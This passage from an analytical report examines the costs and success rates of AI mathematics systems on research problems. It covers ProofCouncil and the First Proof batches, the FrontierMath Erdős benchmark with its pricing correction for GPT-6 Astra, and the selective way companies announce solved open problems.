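The single query cost $8 to $16 on every problem, easy or hard. ProofCouncil stopped early on the four problems that both systems solved, which cost it $36 to $86 each, and every other problem cost it at least $313. A limit of $100 per problem would have cut its total cost by more than three quarters, but it would probably not have solved the two problems that the single query missed.

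One of those was the heat equation problem that GPT-5.5 Pro got wrong in an $11 attempt. ProofCouncil's attempt cost $313 and produced a proof that differed from the human one and established a somewhat stronger result along the way. All three referees rated it essentially flawless.

The most expensive failure cost $951, on a geometry problem by Larry Guth that no system came close to solving. GPT-5.5 Pro made up a theorem in its answer to the same problem. ProofCouncil made some real progress and stated clearly that it hadn't proved the main result. Its answer earned no credit but would still be of some use to a mathematician.

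Schmitt and colleagues also ran ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich, at a cost of about $213 per attempt. Of the 21 answers that researchers had reviewed, five were complete solutions, two were promising and eight contained useful partial progress. The reviewed attempts therefore cost roughly $900 per complete solution. No reviewer reported a false proof among the answers presented as successful, but two answers solved an easier version of the problem. The critic is unlikely to catch such a misreading, because it interprets the question the same way as the author. The developers changed prompts and fixed bugs between runs, so this was not a clean test.

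They also saw the harness repeatedly patch the same fault without getting closer to a proof. They suggest running several author-critic pairs in parallel, which would cost considerably more.

### Harnesses that gained nothing

In June, UCLA's Moonshot harness used the same base model as the single query and cost 41 times as much, but solved exactly the same five problems. In October, MerLean could call both GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, yet it passed three fewer problems than Astra did alone. Siege, Anthropic's harness, passed three problems and submitted no answer to some of the others. A buyer therefore shouldn't expect every harness to produce a gain like ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil was the better of two harnesses on the same model in June, and singling it out for that reason makes its repeat success in October more valuable as evidence.

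The UCLA group has since built another system, Ansatz. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that it passed all ten June problems, including Guth's, counting a partial result on one of them. An AI verifier graded the results, some of which came from searches the group had continued after a first attempt. Jiang and colleagues distinguish these passes from expert validation. Longer searches may have solved the remaining problems, but an AI critic had also approved ProofCouncil's faulty matroid proof, so the score isn't comparable with the referees' verdicts.

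Spending more helped weaker models even less. Humanize ran Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, and spent slightly more than ProofCouncil, but every answer contained major errors. The reviewers judged the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. The team ran Kimi K3 itself, so its $2,000 may not have bought the same amount of computing as $2,000 paid to OpenAI, and a better harness might have solved a few problems. But Astra solved seven with one query each, for less than a fiftieth of the money. Kimi K3 also scored far below Astra on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4.

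Momus gives similar but weaker evidence from June. It cost nearly nine times as much as GPT-5.5 Pro and solved one problem, which every other system also solved. Its developers reported that timeouts had corrupted parts of the run.

### Citations and exposition

ProofCouncil's extra spending seems to have improved its use of the literature. In October, referees found adequate citations in seven of its ten solutions, compared with four of Astra's. In June, they had flagged citation problems in six of its nine submissions and in at least eight of GPT-5.5 Pro's ten. These differences could be due to chance as easily as the difference in correctness, but they favor ProofCouncil in both batches. Its harness also has models that search for papers and check claims against them, which could explain the better citations.

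The checks still missed serious cases. For a June problem related to paper Möbius bands, ProofCouncil followed a published proof by Richard Schwartz, in places line by line. It reused his terminology and the labels in his argument without citing him. Both referees noticed, and the organisers wrote that a journal would probably have immediately rejected such a submission from a human.

Exposition remained poor. A third of ProofCouncil's October answers got negative average scores for it, although *From Solvers to Research* notes that four others got full marks. The harness was designed mainly to find correct proofs, and mathematicians found its writing dense. Schmitt and colleagues, who designed it, propose adding agents that rewrite a finished proof for human readers, but this hasn't been tested. The October scores show only that spending money on correctness doesn't also make the proofs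 clear.

The dollar figures leave out the time people spend checking proofs, which bad writing increases. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading AI solutions was "kind of a painful, thankless task". One June referee estimated an expert would need two days to a week to repair ProofCouncil's von Neumann algebra proof. $926 may be a reasonable price if a harness saves a specialist several days of work on a wrong proof.

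### Unequal access

First Proof raises the concern that access to computing may become a barrier to basic research in mathematics. At October prices, trying 50 lemmas would cost about $180 with single queries to Astra and about $9,400 with ProofCouncil. A well-funded group could easily afford ProofCouncil, but many students and mathematicians at poorer universities could not.

Prices have fallen quickly, which makes the worry less pressing. ProofCouncil solved six or seven problems for $3,186 in June, and Astra alone solved seven for $36 in October. The problems were different, but the October batch allowed longer proofs, so it was probably no easier. Someone who couldn't afford the harness in June could have had similar results by waiting, though a richer group might have proved the theorem in the meantime.

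Free, open-weight models don't yet solve the problem, so mathematicians who want this kind of help depend on a few companies and the prices they set. Epoch AI estimated in May that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones on general benchmarks, but First Proof found a much wider gap on research mathematics. First Proof plans to test open and closed models separately in January 2027 to find out how the open ones fail.

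## FrontierMath Erdős, fixed budgets on open problems

The First Proof organisers knew that each of their problems had a short solution, but nobody knows this about an open problem, so a failed attempt may mean that the budget was too small, that the model wasn't good enough, or that the problem needs ideas nobody has had yet. Companies also choose which attempts to announce. *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao from a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Tao added that the cost often stays secret too. The benchmark, which Epoch AI released on 1 September 2026, fixes the problems and the budget in advance and reports every result.

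### The conjectures and the test

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists 1,217 problems posed by Paul Erdős. When he selected problems for FrontierMath Erdős, 652 of these were unsolved. He chose the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult. Anyone who solved one could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard. His selection reflects his own interests. For example, seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum.

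A program called Comparator checks each Lean proof or disproof against the stated conjecture, to make sure the model hasn't redefined terms or added assumptions. The benchmark has no stored answers that could be wrong, and a model can still solve a false conjecture by disproving it. The translation of a conjecture into Lean could still contain a mistake. Contributors to a Google DeepMind library had already translated 50 of the 68 conjectures, and AI translated the other 18, which Bloom reviewed.

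Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can use mathematical software, search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, keep notes and delegate work to subagents. Some of these tools may not help much. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that neither the library of papers nor the combination of notes and subagents improved accuracy over a basic agent with minimal tools on 492 conjectures about integer sequences from an earlier benchmark, OEIS Open.

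### Two solutions and a pricing slip

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, solved two of the 68 conjectures. It disproved number 74 for $218 and proved number 126 for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra had a budget of more than $300. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software calculated its spending using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that stopped at a recorded cost of $300 had cost $545 to $572 at the actual prices. Epoch AI recalculated every cost from the token counts and gave credit only for solutions that cost at most $300 at those prices. This removed one solution, a disproof of conjecture 1 that had cost $405.

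The correction is fair to the other models, but it can't show how Astra would have done with the right prices. When Astra had actually spent $300, its budget tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left. If the tool had shown that the budget was about to run out, Astra might have written up a half-finished proof sooner or dropped an approach that wasn't working.

Because of the slip, the same 68 attempts also show how many conjectures Astra had solved by each level of spending.

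| Spent per conjecture, at true prices | Solved by then, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| $200 | 0 |
| $250 | 2 |
| $300 | 2 |
| $405 | 3 |
| $545 | 3 |

The last doubling of the budget, from about $272 to $545, added one solved conjecture, or 1.5 percentage points. By the rule McFadyen and colleagues used for the AISI test, this curve was still rising at the cap, but only because of that one solution.

### What the further attempts added

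Epoch AI then gave the same version of Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the agent. These attempts brought the total to five conjectures. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with the roughly $20,000 Epoch AI reports for the benchmark run.

The $20,000 is what the benchmark run would have cost if every failed attempt had stopped at $300. But 65 attempts cost between $545 and $572 each, so the run cost about $37,000 at Astra's prices. That leaves about $183,000 for the further attempts.

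The next table shows how many attempts at each solved conjecture had succeeded by a given cost. It is based on the costs that *FrontierMath Erdős* lists for all 14 successful attempts.

| Conjecture | Attempts | By $100 | By $200 | By $300 | By $700 | By $1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 126 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 548 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
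| 571 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

(Some of the attempts on the last three conjectures probably stopped before $700, so a missing success there doesn't always mean that Astra had spent the money and failed.)

The three conjectures beyond the official score were solved under different conditions. Conjecture 1 needed only the extra money from the pricing error, and was first disproved in the benchmark run itself. A second disproof cost $1,384 and took 84 hours, longer than the benchmark's time limit. The benchmark attempt on conjecture 548 failed after spending about $550, but a later attempt succeeded for $363, so luck or a change in the agent mattered more than budget size. The only proof of conjecture 571 cost $617, more than any benchmark attempt was allowed to spend.

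The additional $183,000 therefore bought two new conjectures, at over $90,000 each. The benchmark run had found three for about $12,000 each.

Repeating attempts at the original budget would apparently not have solved any more conjectures. Astra completed about 200 attempts, or roughly three per conjecture, and nearly all must have passed $300 unless they succeeded first. By $300, they had solved only conjectures 74 and 126, the same two solved with one attempt per conjecture. The comparison isn't exact, because a model given a larger budget may take longer over a proof, but it suggests that longer attempts were more useful here than extra short ones.

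Repeated attempts produced stronger results on Conjecture 126, which Astra had already solved. The conjecture concerns a set of n whole numbers and the primes that divide at least one sum of two different members. Erdős and Turán had proved that the number of such primes is at least a constant times log n, and Erdős asked whether it must grow faster. Astra's proofs used three distinct arguments, which gave lower bounds proportional to n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2). For a set of a million numbers, ignoring constants, these are about 6, 100 and 1,000 primes. All of these count equally as a solution, so the stronger bounds don't raise the score.

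### Chances of success on single conjectures

*FrontierMath Erdős* puts the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, which is $300 divided by a 3% success rate. That is a reasonable estimate for solving any conjecture on the list, but not for solving a particular one, because success rates differ between conjectures. If every attempt had a 3% chance, $10,000 would pay for 33 attempts at whichever conjecture was chosen, with a 63% chance that at least one would succeed. But Astra solved conjecture 74 in all six attempts and conjecture 126 in all four, and ten straight successes would be practically impossible at 3% each.

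The true chances of solving conjectures 74 and 126 are high but not precisely known. A model with a 60% chance on conjecture 74 would succeed six times in a row about 5% of the time, and one with a 50% chance on conjecture 126 would succeed four times in a row about 6% of the time. The chances also depend on the budget. Astra's solutions to conjecture 74 cost between $47 and $271, so with a $100 limit it would have solved the conjecture in only two of the six attempts.

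These repeated successes also make the gap between Astra and the other four models more convincing. A model as good as Astra at this kind of work would probably have solved at least one of conjectures 74 and 126 with a single attempt at each, and none of the other four did. The scores alone are weaker evidence, because two successes out of 68 against none could easily be chance if the conjectures were equally hard.

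One success in three attempts is much weaker evidence, since it is quite compatible with either a 10% or an 80% chance of success. Three failures are similarly weak evidence about any one conjecture, because a model with a 30% chance of solving it would fail all three attempts about a third of the time.

Of the 63 conjectures that Astra never solved, it attempted 56 between two and five times each, for a total of 172 failures, apparently including those from the benchmark run. Because this group excludes any conjecture that Astra solved even once, the 172 failures don't establish that its chance of success on each attempt was below 2%.

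Conjectures 548 and 571, which Astra solved in one of three attempts each, give a better estimate of how many of the 63 were within reach. If Astra has a one-in-three chance per attempt on conjectures like these, it would solve 70% of them within three attempts, so solving two suggests that it missed about one more. If the chance is only 10%, it would solve 27% of them, so solving two suggests that it missed about five more. Either way, most of the list was probably beyond this version of Astra at these budgets.

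### Why the attempts do not make a curve

The increase from 2 problems solved at $20,000 to 5 at $220,000 is very weak evidence of how scores change with budget, because the second figure combines longer attempts, repeated attempts and different versions of the agent. Separating these effects would require knowing the budget and settings of each failed attempt.

Epoch AI also tried some conjectures more often than others. Astra solved Conjecture 74 in all six attempts, while seven of the unsolved conjectures had at most one completed attempt. The overall success rate, 14 out of about 200, therefore depends on which conjectures Epoch AI repeated.

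*FrontierMath Erdős* excludes attempts that broke down for technical reasons and those that hadn't reached a verdict when the paper was written. Excluding the unfinished attempts may also make the success rates look slightly too high. A successful attempt ends when Comparator accepts the proof, often within a day, whereas a failing one continues until its money or time runs out, so attempts that are still running are more likely to be failures.

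A planned experiment with ten attempts at $300 on each of the 68 conjectures would have cost at most $204,000, less than Epoch AI spent, and would have given success rates for every conjecture at every budget up to $300. It would probably have solved fewer conjectures, though. Epoch AI ran the further attempts partly because any solution would interest mathematicians, however the model reached it. It recommends a systematic study as future work.

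### The cost of writing a proof in Lean

A model that fails on this benchmark may have found a correct proof that it couldn't finish in Lean. Published proofs often rely on known theorems, but a Lean proof can use a theorem only if it is already in the library, Mathlib, or if the model proves it from what is there.

Epoch AI gives an extreme example. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. The prose proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean formalisation took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Mathlib didn't contain.

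That formalisation could not have fit within this benchmark's $300 limit. At Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, $300 buys at most six million tokens, or five for each of the 1.2 million lines. A line of Lean usually needs more than that, and the model would also need tokens to find the proof. A model could therefore have had the right idea in the first hour and still have scored zero.

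The solved conjectures fit this explanation. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom describes the arguments for conjectures 74 and 126 as elementary, and the proof of conjecture 548 as surprisingly short. Conjecture 548, which Erdős and Vera Sós proposed in 1962, is that a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree on k points (a tree is a connected network without loops). Astra proved it by listing the points in every possible order and counting, for each order, the links from the first point. If the network has m links, the total is 2m(n − 1)!. Induction shows that the total can't exceed (k − 2)n! if some tree on k points is missing. Comparing the two gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, and very little of the proof requires knowing many theorems.

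But short elementary proofs may be easier to find, in which case the same pattern would appear even if formalisation took no effort. Two of the three attempts at conjecture 548 failed although its proof is short, which suggests that finding the idea was harder than formalising it. Astra managed to write the proof of conjecture 571 in Lean, though it was much harder and, in Bloom's opinion, the most difficult of the five. *FrontierMath Erdős* doesn't report how many of the failed attempts contained a correct argument in words. Reading their transcripts, or giving the models the same budget to write ordinary proofs, would help show how much of the 97% failure rate comes from having to write proofs in Lean.

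### Ten results for $2,000

The secrecy Tao complained about makes some impressively low costs hard to interpret. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions that an internal version of Astra had found to problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000.

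Going by OpenAI's wording, this is the total price, or about $200 per result, though Willison (2026) took it as the price of each result. The total is based on GPT-5.6 Sol's rates as a stand-in for Astra's, which also misled Epoch AI. At Astra's own rates it would be closer to $4,000. It doesn't include preparing the manuscripts, which people did together with the model, or writing the proofs in Lean afterwards.

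The larger omission, which Willison noticed at once, is that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent money on without success. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success, though it hadn't spent much on each.

Epoch AI's data show how much difference this can make. Its 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, or 2% of the $220,000. If it had published only the cheapest solution to each of the five conjectures, it would have reported solving five important open problems for about $1,600, or about $320 each. That is close to OpenAI's figure, but the full cost was $44,000 per problem. OpenAI's failures may have cost much less, particularly if it gave up quickly on each problem and didn't have to write Lean as it went, but nobody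 outside the company can tell from the $2,000.

Choosing problems after seeing which ones a model can solve also raises other models' scores. The mathematician Levent Alpöge gave the ten problems to Claude Fable and, thezvi reports, had solutions to five within 24 hours, using a generic prompt and no internet access. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none of the 68 conjectures that Bloom picked in advance. Models tend to succeed on the same problems, so a list of Astra's successes is a much easier test for Claude than a list of problems nobody has solved. The Lean requirement probably also lowered the score on Bloom's conjectures. Elliot Glazer thought Alpöge's result supported his suspicion that Astra wasn't a step change beyond Sol. The Erdős benchmark is evidence against this, at least on the two conjectures that Astra solves every time and Sol missed.

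Something similar happened with FrontierMath: Open Problems, where each answer is an object that a program can check. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, two outsiders, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got the first solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, on a problem that the mathematician Will Brian and a colleague had failed to solve in 2019. Epoch AI then found that, in its own harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 at xhigh effort and Claude Opus 4.6 at max effort could solve it "at least some of the time". The announcement gives no budgets or success rates, so readers can learn little from it about the value of repeated attempts. Epoch AI intends the set to provide a "denominator" for AI successes, meaning a fixed list of problems against which to count them. But working out the resources needed for each success also requires a record of the failed attempts.

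### Seventeen solved by the end of October

By 29 October 2026, AI systems or people had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Erdős*. So at least 12 of the 63 conjectures that Astra failed to solve were solved within two months of the launch. Astra failed on them because of a limit of that model or of the test, and more attempts of the same kind would have been a poor way to estimate how soon they would be solved.

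The 17 solutions come from the benchmark runs, Epoch AI's other attempts and outsiders, whose budgets Epoch AI doesn't control, so the total isn't a score for any one model. Many came from a single OpenAI release on 6 October. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI attributes these results to an unreleased internal model and says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro.

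This time the number of problems attempted is known. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, about 9% of the number tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) adds that OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Full solutions therefore make up about 6% of the 4,000. That is twice Astra's 3% on Bloom's list, but the problems were different and OpenAI's model didn't have to produce a Lean proof within the budget.

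Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results in the days after the release. Under the Erdős benchmark's rules, the other 58% would have scored zero at that point, as would solutions of special cases. OpenAI said it would add more formalisations as it obtained them, so the 42% partly reflects how recently it had started. Still, requiring Lean proofs can greatly reduce the number of successes. The prose papers were less reliable than the Lean proofs, and by the time Leech and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

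They estimate, very roughly, that three hours of ChatGPT Pro corresponds to between $100 and $1,000. If the model spent the same amount on each of the 4,000 problems, each result cost about 11 times as much including failed attempts, or $1,100 to $11,000. Failures may well have cost more than successes, as they did for Astra, which stopped when it solved a conjecture and otherwise used up the budget. The top of this range is close to Epoch AI's $10,000 per solution, but both estimates are too rough for the agreement to mean much.

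OpenAI has also used far more computing on some problems than the average of three hours. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars. In the October release, OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure for a major result on the Riemann zeta function, and Leech and colleagues infer that this result took far more than three hours of computing. Companies evidently spend very different amounts on different problems, and may save the largest budgets for those that already look promising. If so, the relation between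 cost and success in their announcements partly reflects that choice.

Five of the 68 conjectures come from two problems. One of these problems asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians knew that the answer was 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each. Fortnow's (2026) list of the October papers, in *OpenAI Math Collection*, includes one proving that five colours are not enough. This disproves the conjecture that the answer is 5 but leaves the other two open, so a solver can gain a point without solving the original problem.

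The released proofs will eventually reach the training data of new models. Epoch AI plans to compare those models only on the conjectures that were still open at their training cutoff, which would leave 51 if the cutoff were the end of October. The models it had tested as of 29 October could not have learned the solutions, because the latest published cutoff among them was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68 conjectures. Each further release like OpenAI's will leave fewer open conjectures, and the remaining ones will probably be harder, since the easier ones are likely to be solved first. A later model could then score lower than Astra on the remaining conjectures even if it were better at mathematics.
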